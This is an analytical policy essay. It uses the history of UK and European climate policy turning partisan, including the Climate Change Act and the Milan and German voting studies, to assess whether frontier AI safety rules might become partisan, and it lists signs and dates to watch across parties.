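On 28 October 2008 MPs passed the Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to 3, according to the House of Commons' *Commons Journal 264* (2008). The Act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050 and required governments to set interim five-year "carbon budgets". It also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on them.

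A Labour government introduced Britain's Climate Change Bill, but the Conservatives had pushed for it. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) traces the bill to a draft that two Friends of the Earth campaigners wrote in 2005. According to Friends of the Earth Europe (2008), 412 MPs backed the campaign and more than 200,000 people contacted their MPs about it. David Cameron, then the new Conservative leader, published his own version in September 2006, when Tony Blair's government still thought a law was unnecessary. Cameron also wanted independent experts to have the power to adjust the targets, which Labour refused.

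Conservative MPs were less enthusiastic about the bill than the final vote suggests. It passed its second reading in June by 344 votes to 3, but Challen (2008), in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill*, complained that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it. By Carbon Brief's count, 131 of them, about two-thirds, voted for it in October. According to the Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025), many people saw Cameron's trip to the Arctic, where he hugged a husky, as an attempt to "detoxify" the party's brand. Some Conservative support for the bill therefore probably depended on who led the party.

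The populist right never joined the consensus. Opposition from UKIP, Nigel Farage's former party, began two years before the Act, according to Lockwood's *Right wing populism and the climate change agenda* (2018).

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | UKIP | Began to oppose climate policy |
| October 2008 | Labour, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats | Passed the Climate Change Act |
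| 2015 | UKIP | Promised to repeal the Act |
| June 2019 | Conservative government | Raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero |
| 2021 | Conservative backbenchers | Formed the Net Zero Scrutiny Group |
| March 2022 | Farage and Richard Tice | Began a campaign for a referendum on net zero |
| September 2023 | Conservative government | Delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars |
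| June 2024 | Reform UK | Promised in its manifesto to scrap net zero |
| Early 2025 | Conservatives | Abandoned the 2050 target |
| October 2025 | Conservatives | Promised to repeal the Act |

UKIP opposed climate policy first, but it never won more than one seat at a general election. Opposition spread to the governing Conservatives through the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, whose chairman, Craig Mackinlay, had been UKIP's deputy leader. The group mostly attacked the cost of the net zero target, while gas prices were driving up household bills.

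The Conservatives then found that opposing a green rule could win votes. In July 2023 they unexpectedly held the London seat of Uxbridge after campaigning against a charge on older, more polluting cars, which the Labour mayor was extending to the suburbs. The charge was meant to improve air quality and had little to do with net zero. Two months later Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035.

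E3G's *The politics of populism and climate action* described Reform as the only British party that wanted to remove net zero policies. The Conservatives later joined it. Kemi Badenoch abandoned the net zero target and, as Bob Ward of the London School of Economics noted, promised months later to repeal the whole Climate Change Act. By then Reform was leading the polls. The order of events suggests that Reform put pressure on the Conservatives, but doesn't prove it, since high energy bills gave both parties the same reason to attack net zero.

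Theresa May, whose government had set the net zero target, said Badenoch's pledge to repeal the Climate Change Act "upends 17 years of consensus" (Carbon Brief, *Badenoch backlash*). Badenoch replied that keeping the Act would be "nonsensical" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). Yet the Conservative Party insisted in *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) that it was not giving up on tackling climate change. A party that turned against AI safety rules could likewise keep saying that AI should be safe.

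The sixth carbon budget went through a committee in 2021 without a full Commons debate, according to ECIU's *Analysis*. The seventh passed by 329 votes to 93 on 24 June 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, and the Conservatives and Reform opposed it, according to Holder's *'A decisive moment'* (2026). The policy has survived, but it now depends on which parties have a majority.

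### Milan's car ban and Germany's wind turbines

Two studies help explain why parties can gain from opposing green policies. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) examines Area B, a zone covering most of Milan from which the city's centre-left mayor banned older, more polluting cars. The Lega led the opposition. Its politicians said that Milan was becoming a city for the rich, but did not deny that the air was dirty.

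Colantone and colleagues used a survey of 1,073 car owners. Drivers of old diesels may differ politically from drivers of newer petrol cars, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore took cars of an age at which the city had banned only diesels, and measured the gap in Lega support between diesel and petrol owners. They then subtracted the same gap among owners of slightly newer cars, which the ban did not cover.

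The ban made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the Lega in the 2019 European election, compared with average support of 24.4% in the sample. They reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of a typical resident's annual income. The ban did not apply to them until October 2019, five months after the election, so the prospect of a cost was enough to change votes.

The affected owners had not turned against environmentalism. They were as likely as others to support climate neutrality, and somewhat more interested in paying to plant a tree. But they were 36 points more likely to say that protecting the environment was more a job for governments and big companies than for citizens. Owners who received compensation from the city were no more likely than unaffected drivers to switch to the Lega. That finding is less certain, because owners had to apply for the money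 and some may have received it only after the election.

Otteni and Weisskircher (2021), in *Global warming and polarization*, studied the building of wind turbines, a policy that costs most residents nothing directly. They tracked each municipality's election results across about 11,100 German municipalities between 2013 and 2019, allowing for national swings. Each new turbine raised the AfD's vote share by 0.5% and the Greens' by 0.28%. These are relative changes, so five turbines, the average for places that built any, would lift the AfD from 12% to only about 12.3%. The result for the Greens is less robust, since in one version of the analysis it holds only in smaller municipalities.

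The effect is much smaller than Milan's. Both the most vocal supporters of wind power and its most vocal opponents gained, which suggests that turbines drew attention to an existing dispute between the parties. A data centre could do the same for AI if the parties had already taken opposite sides, but most of them haven't done so on frontier safety.

### Economic losses or ideology

Lockwood considers two explanations for the populist right's hostility to climate policy. The first, which is economic, is that globalisation and new technology have damaged the prospects of some workers, who have turned to populist parties, and that climate policy threatens these workers with further job losses and higher taxes.

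He finds this unconvincing on its own. Coal miners make up at most 0.5% of the workforce even in Poland and Australia, and populist parties oppose climate policy even in countries with no significant fossil fuels to protect. These parties have also grown in countries that shield workers fairly well from economic change. Hardship also cannot explain why so many of these voters choose the populist right over the populist left, which generally accepts climate policy.

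Lockwood prefers an ideological explanation, in which populists see climate change as a cause championed by a liberal, cosmopolitan elite. Its science comes from an international panel and its targets from United Nations negotiations, while the policies are complicated and their benefits distant. Populists can also cast scientists and environmentalists as a special interest that has captured the government. They are mainly hostile to immigration and the EU, so climate policy is "collateral damage". Lockwood called these conclusions tentative, but he has since restated them in the University of Sussex's *Why is populism so hostile to the climate agenda?*. He also warns there that a good economic case will not be enough to win populists over.

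His account is compatible with the Milan study, in which drivers reacted to a financial loss but kept their environmental views. He mainly explains why parties take up the cause, while Colantone and colleagues explain why some voters reward them. The Lega was already sceptical of green policy before Milan announced the ban, and the ban gave it angry drivers to recruit.

If populist right parties oppose climate policy because of ideology rather than cost, AI safety is in some danger of becoming partisan even if it costs voters nothing. Like climate policy, it depends on scientists' warnings, international summits and specialised public bodies, and its worst risks are hard to picture.

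### Four conditions, applied to AI

The British and European evidence suggests that four conditions allowed climate policy to become partisan. Households faced visible costs, opponents were organised, they could blame the rules on a distrusted elite, and a mainstream party was open to pressure from a rival.

Frontier AI rules are far from meeting the condition on costs. The House of Lords voted by 61 to 60 to regret the seventh carbon budget, on the grounds that it meant higher energy prices and required people to eat less meat and dairy (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). Voters can easily picture such costs, whether or not the claims are fair. Carbon Brief cites the Climate Change Committee's estimate that net zero will cost about £70 per person per year, and an energy expert's view that gas prices were the main cause of high bills.

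The duties on frontier models fall on a few companies, most of them American. As a hypothetical example, if ten developers each spent €50 million a year complying with EU rules and recovered all of it from the EU's 450 million residents, each resident would pay about €1.10 a year. It would not appear as a separate charge on their bills.

Delay would be easier to notice. Apple and Meta held back some AI products from the EU in 2024, citing digital laws other than AI safety rules. If a company held back a model that people wanted for work, a populist could blame safety rules. A long pause or a ban on superintelligence could also cost the economy much more than testing does. Mass job losses would be visible too, but voters would probably blame the companies for them rather than the rules.

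AI safety fits the condition about elites better. The AI Security Institute and the Commission's AI Office both employ technical specialists, and some of the campaigners' money comes from philanthropists who made their fortunes in technology. According to Carbon Brief, Badenoch falsely claimed that the Climate Change Committee wanted people to eat insects, and an obscure body that tests AI models could attract similar stories. But AI companies are an elite too, and many Reform voters distrust them. Populists rarely attacked oil companies as vigorously as they attacked climate scientists, but on AI they could choose to target either the companies or the safety specialists and campaigners.

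Technology companies and the US government are well organised, but rules on frontier AI have not been their main target in Europe. Westminster has no known equivalent of the Net Zero Scrutiny Group for AI. The best-organised MPs are those who want frontier rules, including supporters of ControlAI's campaign. Their support is a weak safeguard against partisanship, because Friends of the Earth had far more MPs behind it in 2008 and climate policy still became partisan.

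Britain's Conservatives have a strong reason to copy Reform, because under the country's electoral system two parties competing for the same right-wing voters can both lose seats. Lockwood and Lockwood found that right-wing populists had a muted effect on climate policy in countries with proportional representation and coalition governments. Germany may therefore be less exposed to this pressure than Britain, although its Christian Democrats already want a lighter AI Act for their own reasons.

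Badenoch could equally put pressure on Reform over AI, but a party fears a rival only on issues that change how people vote, and so far AI has that effect on very few voters.

### Climate action was popular too

Voters of all parties worry about AI, and very large majorities want strong laws. That support may not protect safety rules, because the AfD campaigned against Germany's energy transition even though voters liked renewable energy. In the surveys that Otteni and Weisskircher used, average support for expanding renewable energy stayed between 4.3 and 4.36 on a five-point scale from 2017 to 2019, while the AfD was campaigning. The Potsdam research institute RIFS also found widespread support for the transition alongside local resistance to particular projects.

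Support for the specific measure, building more onshore wind turbines, was less stable, falling from 3.89 to 3.31 on the same scale in a single year. For *AfD vs. the Greens, the East vs. the West, Wind vs. Solar Energy*, Diermeier and Weisskircher (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 Germans in 2024 and found that views on wind power were more closely tied to party loyalty than views on solar power. They attribute this to the fiercer political conflict over wind, though turbines are also harder to ignore than solar panels.

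Polls about "strong laws" for AI resemble polls about renewable energy in general. They measure support for a goal before any large party has attacked a particular way of reaching it, so they are poor evidence that a licensing system or a new regulator would stay popular.

AI safety rules differ from climate policy, however, in what they cost voters. Milan's drivers supported environmental action but still voted for the Lega because they stood to lose thousands of euros. No comparable group of voters would lose money if OpenAI had to test a model more carefully, so voters are much less likely to revolt against rules for frontier AI than they were against green policies.

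But few voters would have a personal reason to defend such rules either. Climate policy has created companies and jobs that depend on it, and business leaders were among those who criticised Badenoch's pledge. Frontier testing supports a small number of specialists, and the public doesn't see any harm it prevents. A party leader who turned against testing for ideological reasons might gain few votes, but would probably lose few as well.

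## Signs that a party is taking either path

If a leader can turn against frontier testing without losing many votes, the change could come quickly and polls would give little warning. Manifestos, recorded votes and budgets are better evidence. It helps to decide in advance how much evidence would be enough, because an observer who already expects a party to follow Donald Trump can usually find a quotation that seems to prove it.

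In the table, a strong sign is at least four times as likely to come from a party on the path in question as from one that isn't. It would raise the estimated probability that a party is on that path from 50% to at least 80%, or from 20% to at least 50%. A moderate sign is two to four times as likely, and a weak one less than twice as likely. These ratios are judgements, since too few parties have taken up AI safety for anyone to measure them.

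| Indicates | Sign | Where it would appear | Threshold | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory path | Pledge to repeal frontier rules or close a safety institute | Manifesto or coalition agreement | Names the rules or the institute; "less red tape" is not enough | Strong |
| Deregulatory path | Party-line vote against frontier rules | Roll-call votes | At least 90% of the party's voting members oppose a text limited to frontier AI | Strong, but weak for a party that rejects most EU laws |
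| Deregulatory path | Claim that safety is a pretext for censorship or foreign control | Speeches and interviews | The leader or responsible spokesperson says it about model testing, twice, at least a month apart | Moderate |
| Deregulatory path | Starving a safety body of money while in government | Budgets and staffing figures | Its budget falls by a quarter or more, and faster than its ministry's | Strong |
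| Tech-sceptic path | Party-line vote for limits on AI companies | Roll-call votes | At least 90% support compulsory tests, licences or shutdown powers | Strong |
| Tech-sceptic path | Campaign on jobs or children | National adverts, petitions and leaflets | Lasts three months and demands a law that binds AI companies | Moderate |
| Tech-sceptic path | Alliance with a union or church | Joint statement or bill | Both organisations sign the same specific demand | Moderate |
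| Lasting consensus | Sponsorship of a frontier measure with rivals | Bills, amendments and motions | Sponsors come from the populist right, centre-right and left, and no leader disowns it | Moderate |
| Lasting consensus | Safety body survives a change of government | The new government's first two budgets | A government that includes the populist right keeps the testing work and most of the money | Strong |
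| Other parties reacting | Mainstream right party follows the populist right | Manifestos and votes | It reverses its own published position within a year of the populist party's move | Moderate |
| Other parties reacting | Centre or left party drops a measure because the populist right backs it | Votes and withdrawn signatures | It opposes a measure it had supported and gives the new ally as a reason | Strong |

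### Applying the thresholds

The 90% threshold applies to national parties, because groups in the European Parliament don't always set a line. In October 2025, for example, the ECR let each national delegation vote as it wished on motions of censure against Ursula von der Leyen (Lemaire, 2025, *The ECR turns its fire on Left, not von der Leyen*). In Britain, party managers give MPs voting instructions in private, so outsiders can only infer a party line from the result. If fewer than ten members vote, as is likely with Reform UK, 90% means all of them, and the leader should be among them. Because the AfD opposes most EU laws, its votes in the Bundestag are better evidence than its votes in Strasbourg.

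Signs of the tech-sceptic path also need checking to see whether the party's demand concerns frontier models at all. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) traced hostility to AI to environmental objections to data centres, artists' protests over copyright and parents' worries about children. A party could campaign on all three without mentioning model testing. It might also keep its distance from activists, because OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suffered two attacks in the month the article appeared, and a party that campaigns on law and order would not want to seem sympathetic to the attackers.

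Giorgia Meloni's warning at the UIL congress about jobs would not count as an alliance, because she and the union did not sign a joint demand. It would count towards a campaign only if Fratelli d'Italia kept repeating it and called for a law.

A sensible rule is to reclassify a party after one strong sign or two independent moderate ones, and to record it as "divided" if signs of the opposite path are equally strong. If Nigel Farage called model testing censorship in a speech and repeated it on the radio the next morning, that would count as one sign.

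### False alarms

Several kinds of news look like signs and usually aren't:

- One member's remark. Edgar Naujok's praise for Trump's AI policy in November 2025 said little about the AfD until the parliamentary group praised that policy in a motion seven months later.
- A vote against Brussels. A party may reject an AI law because it rejects EU laws in general, or support a delay to the AI Act that leaves the frontier duties alone.
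- An attack on speech rules. When von der Leyen proposed a centre to monitor disinformation, The European Conservative's *Left to Right, MEPs Tear Into von der Leyen's Hollow Agenda* called it an office to control speech. The centre would have had no role in testing models.
- A conference. The Patriots' foundation held one on AI in September 2025, and The European Conservative's *Patriots Foundation Urges Pluralism and Deregulation Over EU Tech Control* warned in its report of a regulatory maze that stifles innovation and curtails free speech. That is the deregulatory argument almost word for word, but six months later the Patriots tabled no amendment to the frontier duties.
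- An opponent's accusation. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens complained in April that the EPP had found a far-right majority to delay the talks. Yet the final deal in June passed mainly with votes from the centre.
- The defeat of an AfD motion. Germany's established parties normally vote down the AfD's motions whatever they contain, so this would not show that they had turned against a safety measure.
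- Worried voters. NatCen cites American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky and still opposed regulatory oversight.

Agreement on general statements can also be a false sign of consensus, because parties that agree on them may still vote against each other's remedies. In a 2026 debate on cybersecurity, almost nobody in the European Parliament disputed that Europe had fallen behind in technology, according to The European Conservative's *Europe's Cyber Wake-Up*. In Marseille, French parties agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, as Regards reported.

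### Dates to watch

| Date | Occasion | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 meeting in Miami | Reform UK's response to the standards that the AI Security Institute is due to publish beforehand |
| Winter 2026–27 | Expected coalition talks between Spain's People's Party and Vox | Any commitment on the AI Act or on Spain's AI supervisory agency |
| 18 April and 2 May 2027 | French presidential election | Whether Marine Le Pen's exemptions from the AI Act would cover general-purpose models |
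| During 2027 | Britain's G20 presidency | Whether populist right leaders call the Manchester Compact foreign control, or too weak |
| October or November 2027 | Polish parliamentary election | Whether PiS and Konfederacja mention frontier models or only online speech |
| By late December 2027 | Italian parliamentary election | Whether Fratelli d'Italia defends its AI law and the Lega makes separate promises |
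| By August 2029 | British general election | Whether Reform's manifesto mentions frontier rules or the AI Security Institute |

Spain held its 2027 general election early, in November 2026, and does not have to hold another until 2030. The next document in which Vox might commit itself to a position on AI safety is therefore a coalition agreement. That would be better evidence than a manifesto, because the People's Party would have to accept it too.

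The French election is the first in which a populist right candidate could win executive power in a country with its own frontier developer. The candidates debated AI 134 days before the first round (RTL, *Débat sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). RTL's headline was about the civil service, which Édouard Philippe wanted to reorganise and Raphaël Glucksmann wanted to protect from job cuts. AI could therefore become a campaign issue in France without any argument about frontier safety.

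Some of the most informative votes have no date yet. In Germany, the Bundestag has yet to hold its final vote on the Greens' motion about powerful AI systems. In Britain, MPs could vote on emergency shutdown powers as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A government AI bill would be a clearer test. Ministers said in August 2026 that they might regulate if voluntary measures failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests* (2026).

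At EU level, the most important vote would be on an amendment to the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Von der Leyen may have made a proposal to strengthen those duties more likely in September 2026, when she called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced talks with the leading American AI companies (Soares and Jahangir 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

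Observers could more easily misread votes on the EU Kids Act, which von der Leyen announced in the same speech. She wants no social media for children under 13 and no personal accounts for those under 15. Soares and Jahangir expected the proposal to cover AI chatbots too. A party might support the law to protect families, or oppose it as censorship, without having any view on frontier models.

### A British minister rejects an AI law

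On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, Labour's business secretary, rejected a law to regulate frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed one. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Labour seems to be taking the deregulatory path, a week after its own prime minister warned of a tipping point.

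The remarks pass the first checks. They were about frontier safety rules themselves, not speech or Brussels, and they came from a cabinet minister, who carries more weight than a single backbencher. They also matched what the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in October. Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright argument overstated the law, since copying without a licence mainly exposes a developer to civil claims.

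Labour still did not meet the threshold for any sign of the deregulatory path. Reynolds objected to making testing compulsory, but he did not call it a pretext, and his government was increasing funding for the institute that does it. Labour had not voted down a frontier bill or promised to close a safety body either.

Labour does not appear to be following Reform UK either, because Reform has no known position on frontier rules. Reynolds's stated reason was American power. Officials similarly feared that a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American tools, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

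Labour's position is best recorded as "divided". Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become normal. But Methven (2026) noted in *Who'll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?* that Metreweli preferred a "moral framework" to a law, which she thought would be too slow. The strongest criticism of the government's caution came from the left, with Methven, writing for the left-wing outlet Novara Media, attacking Reynolds for giving up on both a pause and regulation.

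The episode matters most for what Reform might do next. If Labour will not legislate, Reform cannot distinguish itself by opposing a bill, but it could accuse ministers of letting Washington decide what laws Britain may pass. That argument suits a nationalist party and leads towards the tech-sceptic path. For now this is only an opportunity, and Reform would have to demand compulsory tests or vote for them to show that it had taken that path.

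### What officials and campaigners could do

Campaigners could brief the party before its leader takes a position, to prevent a party-line vote against frontier rules. PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to frontier development, has summarised existing AI safety legislation for British MPs. About half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI signed its statement. Civil servants have less freedom to approach opposition parties, but the prime minister can authorise talks between them before a general election. Those talks could cover what the AI Security Institute does and which companies give it access.

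Briefing politicians early can backfire, however. A public request for support might force Farage to take a position while his party still leans towards deregulation. Private conversations with individual MPs and advisers carry less risk, but campaigners may still lose some supporters on the left who don't want to help Reform look responsible.

The best protection against the charge of censorship is to keep frontier AI bills separate from speech rules. A bill could cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, leave out online content, and give Ofcom no new powers. The EU did the opposite when it added a ban on fake nude images to the omnibus, which made votes on the package harder to interpret. But a narrow bill would lose some of the most popular measures. Child protection matters a good deal to the older, Reform-leaning voters in Diffusion's survey, and a government that struggles to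 find parliamentary time for one AI bill is unlikely to find time for a second that covers child protection.

Campaigners face a similar choice over copyright. LabourList's *The first AI culture war is here* warned that a false choice between deregulating for growth and regulating to protect artists would suit the Conservatives or Reform. Campaigners could avoid that framing by presenting model testing as a matter of national security, but they would then give up the demand to pay creators, which scored highest in Diffusion's message tests.

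If a party threatened to close a safety institute, officials could explain what the country would lose. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and that an industry employing more than 12,500 people has grown around it. The paper also notes that Conservative and Labour governments both helped build Britain's AI capacity, which makes it harder to dismiss the institute as a Labour project.

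Parliament could go further and establish the institute in law, so that a minister could not close it without a vote. The Climate Change Committee has that protection, but the Conservatives still promised to repeal the law that created it. A law might also turn a little-known team of specialists into a target, and if it gave the institute powers over companies, it could endanger the access that Reynolds wants to keep.

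If a party began to campaign on jobs or children, safety groups could offer it a specific measure to add, such as independent tests of the models behind children's chatbots. But the party might take the publicity and drop the measure. Diffusion suggests that advocates with mostly urban and online networks may be missing the Reform-leaning voters who rely on traditional media, so it would be worth trying to reach them through local newspapers and radio.

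Churches and unions could help if they asked for the same tests. The Vatican already influences how Meloni talks about AI. Unions would have less influence on Reform, because several of Britain's largest fund Labour.

Sharing the credit would make consensus more durable. Andy Burnham could invite opposition spokespeople to G20 events and let MPs from other parties sponsor amendments that the government intended to accept. But a prime minister has little reason to give a rival that standing, and Labour also has to consider voters it might lose to the Greens.

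It would be harder to stop other parties from abandoning a measure once the populist right supports it. Sponsors could agree beforehand to judge a bill by its text, whoever votes for it. In Germany, where the other parties refuse on principle to cooperate with the AfD, they would probably have to draft their own bill and accept that the AfD might vote for it.
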